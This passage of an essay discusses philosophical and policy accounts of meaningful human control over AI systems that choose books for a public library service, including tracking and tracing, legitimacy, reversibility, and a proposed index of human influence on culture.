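The most fully developed condition comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many scholars and policymakers had accepted that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a two-part account, intended for civilian systems too.

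They call the first part tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would act differently if either were different. A system can get good results without doing this. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves stood in it. The loans system could make a similar mistake. If a branch in a town with many Polish readers closed for six months of repairs, its loans of Polish books would fall to zero, and the system might stop buying them even though the readers were still there.

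The second part is tracing. At least one person who designs or runs the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an army that fails this condition because the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The library's software supplier and its head of acquisitions could easily be in the same position.

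Putting a person "in the loop" does not satisfy either part. A librarian who had to approve the system's decisions on all 60,000 titles would have to review about 270 every working day, spending less than two minutes on each. People can keep control without approving anything if they limit where a system operates. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control in a lane of its own.

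This helps the loans system. The service could limit it to ordering extra copies of books with long waiting lists. For those orders, predicted loans are nearly all that matters, and the head of acquisitions could fully understand what the system does. The reading system is more likely to track the reasons for buying a difficult first novel, but perhaps nobody understands it well enough to meet the tracing condition.

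*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can also track immediate reasons but fail to track longer-term ones. The loans system might meet every request for crime novels while the service gradually stopped helping people find books they hadn't thought to ask for.

### When the reasons run out

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the harder problem that reasons often fail to settle a choice. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person is deciding whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal.

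Choices between books are often like this. Suppose the service can buy one more title, either the ferry pilot's novel or a history of a mining village. Taking a pound off the price of the history clearly wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the two books were exactly equal. When the balance of reasons doesn't favour either book, a system can't use it to choose. It also can't properly explain its choice by naming one good thing about the book it picked. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear, with the only explanation being that the banana is creamy.

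Librarians face the same difficulty, but 30 of them will settle it in different ways. A single system that always favoured novels in such cases would skew the whole national collection towards them, even though nobody could call any one purchase a mistake.

One remedy Kozlovski considers is for the system to flag these cases and leave them to people, though this could make it much less useful if they are common. A library could probably manage, since each of the 30 librarians would have 80 decisions a year if one purchase in five had no clear answer. A social media feed would produce far too many. The reading system might be able to recognise such cases, but the loans system wouldn't, because it always produces a number and favours the higher one, even when the difference is between 41.3 and 41.2 predicted loans.

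Another objection is that the boundaries of what people are supposed to control can be unclear. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the idea to science, notes that the original account dealt with clearly identifiable systems such as a drone or a tank. The head of acquisitions can answer for a book that the service didn't buy. But if hardly anyone writes in the ferry pilot's dialect twenty years from now, no one person could answer for that, because schools, publishers and parents will also have contributed to it.

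Control also doesn't guarantee a good library. If a minister told the service to avoid books that criticise the government, and the reading system reliably followed that instruction, the system could satisfy both tracking and tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient, and their definition leaves open whose reasons a system should follow.

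### The right to decide and the chance to object

In *Lecture I*, Seth Lazar (2024) asks what people with governing power use it for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. Good answers to the first two questions do not settle the third. He thinks the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, often reaches reasonable decisions by impeccable procedures. But in his view it has no authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally and authority has to come from the community through democratic procedures. A public library is closer to meeting this condition because elected politicians fund it, although approving a library budget is very different from approving a system that decides which books a country's readers come across.

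When rulers use power, Lazar wants the people they govern to help write the rules, to see how the rules work, and to be able to hold someone to account if the rulers apply them inconsistently or abuse them. People should also be able to resist when everything else fails. Law provides some of this without anyone planning it. Nobody can follow a law they have never heard of, so lawmakers have to publish it, and people can break it openly in protest. Software can enforce a rule that people don't know about. Lazar imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Its residents can't break the rules, so the designers never have to tell them the rules.

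Readers can't ask why a library didn't buy the ferry novel if they have never heard of it, though they can complain about a book they dislike on the shelf. The service could publish a list of the 48,000 titles its system turns down each year, with reasons, and let readers, authors and publishers appeal.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. People must be able to question the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose. He doubts that human review solves the problem, because some software is too complex to interpret. Where experts can interpret the software, the public would have to depend on them.

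Danaher is concerned with decisions that coerce people. A library forces nobody to read anything, but taxpayers can't refuse to pay for it, and people who can't afford books may have nowhere else to go. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. That seems right for the library. A reader who can't follow how the system chose between two cookery books has no real grievance. But if the service has a duty to buy books in every national language, and nobody can tell whether the system is neglecting one of them, the opacity is a serious fault.

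The ferry novel's author would face a different problem in appealing each system's decision. The loans system predicted three loans for the book and required twelve. She could check how accurate such predictions have been, but arguing for the book's merits wouldn't help, because the calculation doesn't include them. That argument might succeed with the reading system, but she couldn't be sure that the reason it gave for the rejection was the real one. Lazar notes that legal systems also let officials apply vague standards, but expect those officials to have proper authority and to answer for abusing it. A language model that applies vague principles has the same discretion but isn't accountable for abusing it.

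So a librarian should read the book before deciding an appeal. If people appealed against one rejection in a hundred, each of the 30 librarians would have 16 books to read a year. The bigger weakness is that appeals favour whoever is best organised. A few dozen campaigners could send hundreds of complaints about books on one subject, while the people who would have enjoyed those books kept quiet. The service would have to decide appeals on their arguments and ignore the number of signatures.

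In *Lecture II* (2024), Lazar applies his three questions to online attention. He grants that chronological feeds treat people more equally, because nobody ranks one person's post above another's, but they leave all the filtering to the user. A library that avoided judging books by buying every new one in order of publication would be neutral, but it would run out of money within months.

### Several selectors and a way back

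The library service could also divide the selection between its system and people. It might let the system spend 60 per cent of the budget and leave the rest to branch librarians and panels of readers. Sahoo compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, because it helps stop one failure from spreading everywhere, and argues that people who govern AI from a single cultural viewpoint would speed up the harm they want to prevent.

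This can reduce borrowing. If people borrowed the system's choices 10 times a year on average and everyone else's 8 times, the average would drop from 10 to 9.2. Those lost loans aren't necessarily a waste, because loans are only one measure of a good choice. In the simulation by Czaplicka and colleagues, a mixture of sources did better than complete reliance on a recommender with perfect information.

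A more awkward problem is that the selectors may not be independent. If branch librarians look up the system's predictions before they choose, the library's 500 selectors could act more like one. The service can make narrow systems differ on purpose, for instance by having one buy books that are likely to be borrowed and another buy on subjects that the shelves lack. This is harder with language models, which may share blind spots whatever their instructions.

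The service would also need a way to take the work back. It could cancel the contract in a day, but it couldn't recover the books it had thrown out or the small presses that had closed for lack of orders. Readers would keep the tastes they had acquired in the meantime, much as people on X kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

Human control would also require people who still knew how to choose books. The nearest example in Danaher's article is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigned each item to whatever shelf had space, so very different products ended up side by side. This was apparently much more efficient than sorting by type, but workers needed the algorithm to plot their route to each item, and knowing how to organise a warehouse no longer helped them. Danaher adds that introducing human review may be very difficult once opaque systems dominate a field.

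A library service would lose its skill at choosing books more slowly. If a tenth of its librarians left each year and it replaced none of them, 14 would remain after seven years, and none of those would have chosen a book in that time. To prevent this, the service could let librarians choose all the books at 50 branches and change which 50 every few years.

That would be expensive, and some evidence suggests that experts can make the results worse. Danaher cites chess played by teams of people and computers, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. This is a good reason not to have librarians overrule the system title by title, but it doesn't count against letting them run their own branches. A library may also wait decades to find out whether it was right, whereas a chess team finds out at the end of the game.

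The loans system would be easier to reverse than the reading system, because it takes over a forecast and leaves most of the judgement to people. The reading system takes over the skill people would need to replace it.

### An index of human influence

The 50 branches would let the service compare the system's effects with what librarians do. For whole countries, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture. It has four parts, each scored from 0 to 1:

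- Production is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans make, with more weight for channels that reach more people.
- Participation is the share of social time that people spend with other people instead of with AI.
- Diversity is the variety of what AI produces or selects, compared with the variety of what humans produce.

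The index is a weighted average of the four:

index = Σ *w*ₖ*π*ₖ

Here *π*ₖ is the score for part *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. With equal weights and scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the index is 0.575. If humans stop selecting anything, the second score falls from 0.2 to zero, but the index falls only to 0.525, so a government that watched only the total might hardly notice the change.

Sahoo proposes a separate trigger for each part. If any score falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators must hold a review in which the organisations that deploy the AI bear the burden of proof. But with a limit of five points, the score for selection could fall by four points a year and reach zero in five years without a review. The proposal therefore also sets a warning threshold for each part, which applies however slowly the score falls.

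The diversity score can rise when human output becomes less varied, and separate triggers don't fix this flaw. The score divides the entropy of the AI's output by the entropy of human output. Entropy measures variety and rises when works are spread evenly over more categories. If people write equally in eight languages, the entropy is 3 bits. If AI output is divided equally among four of them, its entropy is 2 bits and the score is 0.67. If writers then give up the four languages missing from the AI's output, the entropy of human output also falls to 2 bits and the score rises to 1, even though half the languages have disappeared. Sahoo acknowledges that AI could erode the human baseline and says that the minimum score would then need recalibrating.

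Citizen assemblies would set the weights and limits. Sahoo wants these to be permanent bodies with rotating members chosen by lottery, and guaranteed places for groups such as linguistic minorities and indigenous communities. They would work in 18-month cycles with independent advisers, and regulators would have to follow their decisions, subject to court review. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before use, because he fears people whose tastes have changed won't recognise what they have lost. In the library's case, an assembly could decide before the service signed a contract how much of the budget people should still control and which languages the shelves must include.

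Sahoo accepts that organised interests could capture an assembly, and that asking what a community values can fix in place an identity its own members dispute. An assembly might also vote for more AI culture and lower the index. He would respect that decision while keeping the means to reverse it. His rule for allocating seats may be the hardest part to defend. It gives historically marginalised communities seats according to their "cultural stake" rather than their share of the electorate, so somebody must decide the size of each stake before the assembly can meet. People who lost influence as a result could fairly ask where the authority for that decision came from.

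### Does a human decision mean human control?

Sahoo defines the selection score in two ways. The main proposal counts decisions that humans make. The detailed formula counts decisions with "meaningful human oversight", which requires a person who can override the system and a record of overrides above some minimum rate. If the library's system chose every book and a librarian reversed 3 per cent of its choices, the score could be 0 on the first definition and 1 on the second.

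The minimum override rate is a sensible guard against rubber-stamping, but it also encourages pointless interference. A librarian who agreed with the system would still have to overrule it to meet the minimum, and as the system improved, she would have to reverse more good choices.

Counting human decisions doesn't measure control either. People chose every download in the Music Lab experiment, yet nobody could direct which songs won. Spotify's human editors consult the same kind of data as the software. If an assembly reserved a fifth of the library's budget for small presses and could change that share every year, while the loans system picked every title within that rule, people would make none of the individual selections. They would still have more say over the collection than most publics have over any part of their culture.

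Testing what happens when people try to change something would be more informative. The assembly could ask for twice as many translated books, then check a year later whether the shelves had changed, whether there had been other changes nobody wanted, and whether the service could restore the old balance. This would make the tracking condition observable. The loans system would double the number exactly, probably by adding translated thrillers. The reading system might infer that the assembly wanted readers to encounter unfamiliar countries and ways of writing, but it would be harder to prove that it had done what the assembly asked.

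### If nobody can steer a culture

These conditions might seem pointless if culture is too complex to steer. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) give this idea some support in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, though they don't claim that culture is too complex to steer. They argue that AI can now measure culture in enough detail to help predict which discoveries separate scientists will make at almost the same time. But developers also use the same technology to build agents that take part in culture and change it. As a result, they argue, something like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle applies to culture, and the more precisely the models measure its position, the less reliably they can forecast where it will go.

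The comparison with physics is an analogy, but the mechanism is believable. If the library announced that its system expected a boom in novels about the sea, publishers would commission more of them, readers would see more, and the announcement would help cause the boom. Sahoo's index has the same problem, because once regulators act on a score, companies will design their systems to do well on it, and the score will become a less accurate measure of what is happening.

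People can still influence culture when they can't predict which works will succeed. Music Lab's researchers made songs' success more unequal, but they couldn't predict which songs would win. A library can't predict which of this year's novels people will love in 2060, but it can decide how many presses and languages its novels come from and how many judges help select them.

In *Lecture II*, Lazar distinguishes holding power to account from ruling. He describes publics that form in response to power, criticise the people who have it and suggest better ideas, without governing anything. He credits public anger at large technology companies with contributing to new regulation in the European Union. Readers and authors could hold a library to account in this way even if nobody could predict how their criticism would affect literature.

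The case for some of the conditions is stronger if culture is hard to predict. A service that can't foresee every effect has more reason to divide the budget, keep people in practice and sign short contracts. If it could, it might safely hand everything to one system and let its librarians go. Tracing becomes weaker, because it would be unfair to blame the head of acquisitions for effects nobody could have expected. She could still answer for whether she looked for problems, and for what she did when a branch reported that its Polish shelves were empty.
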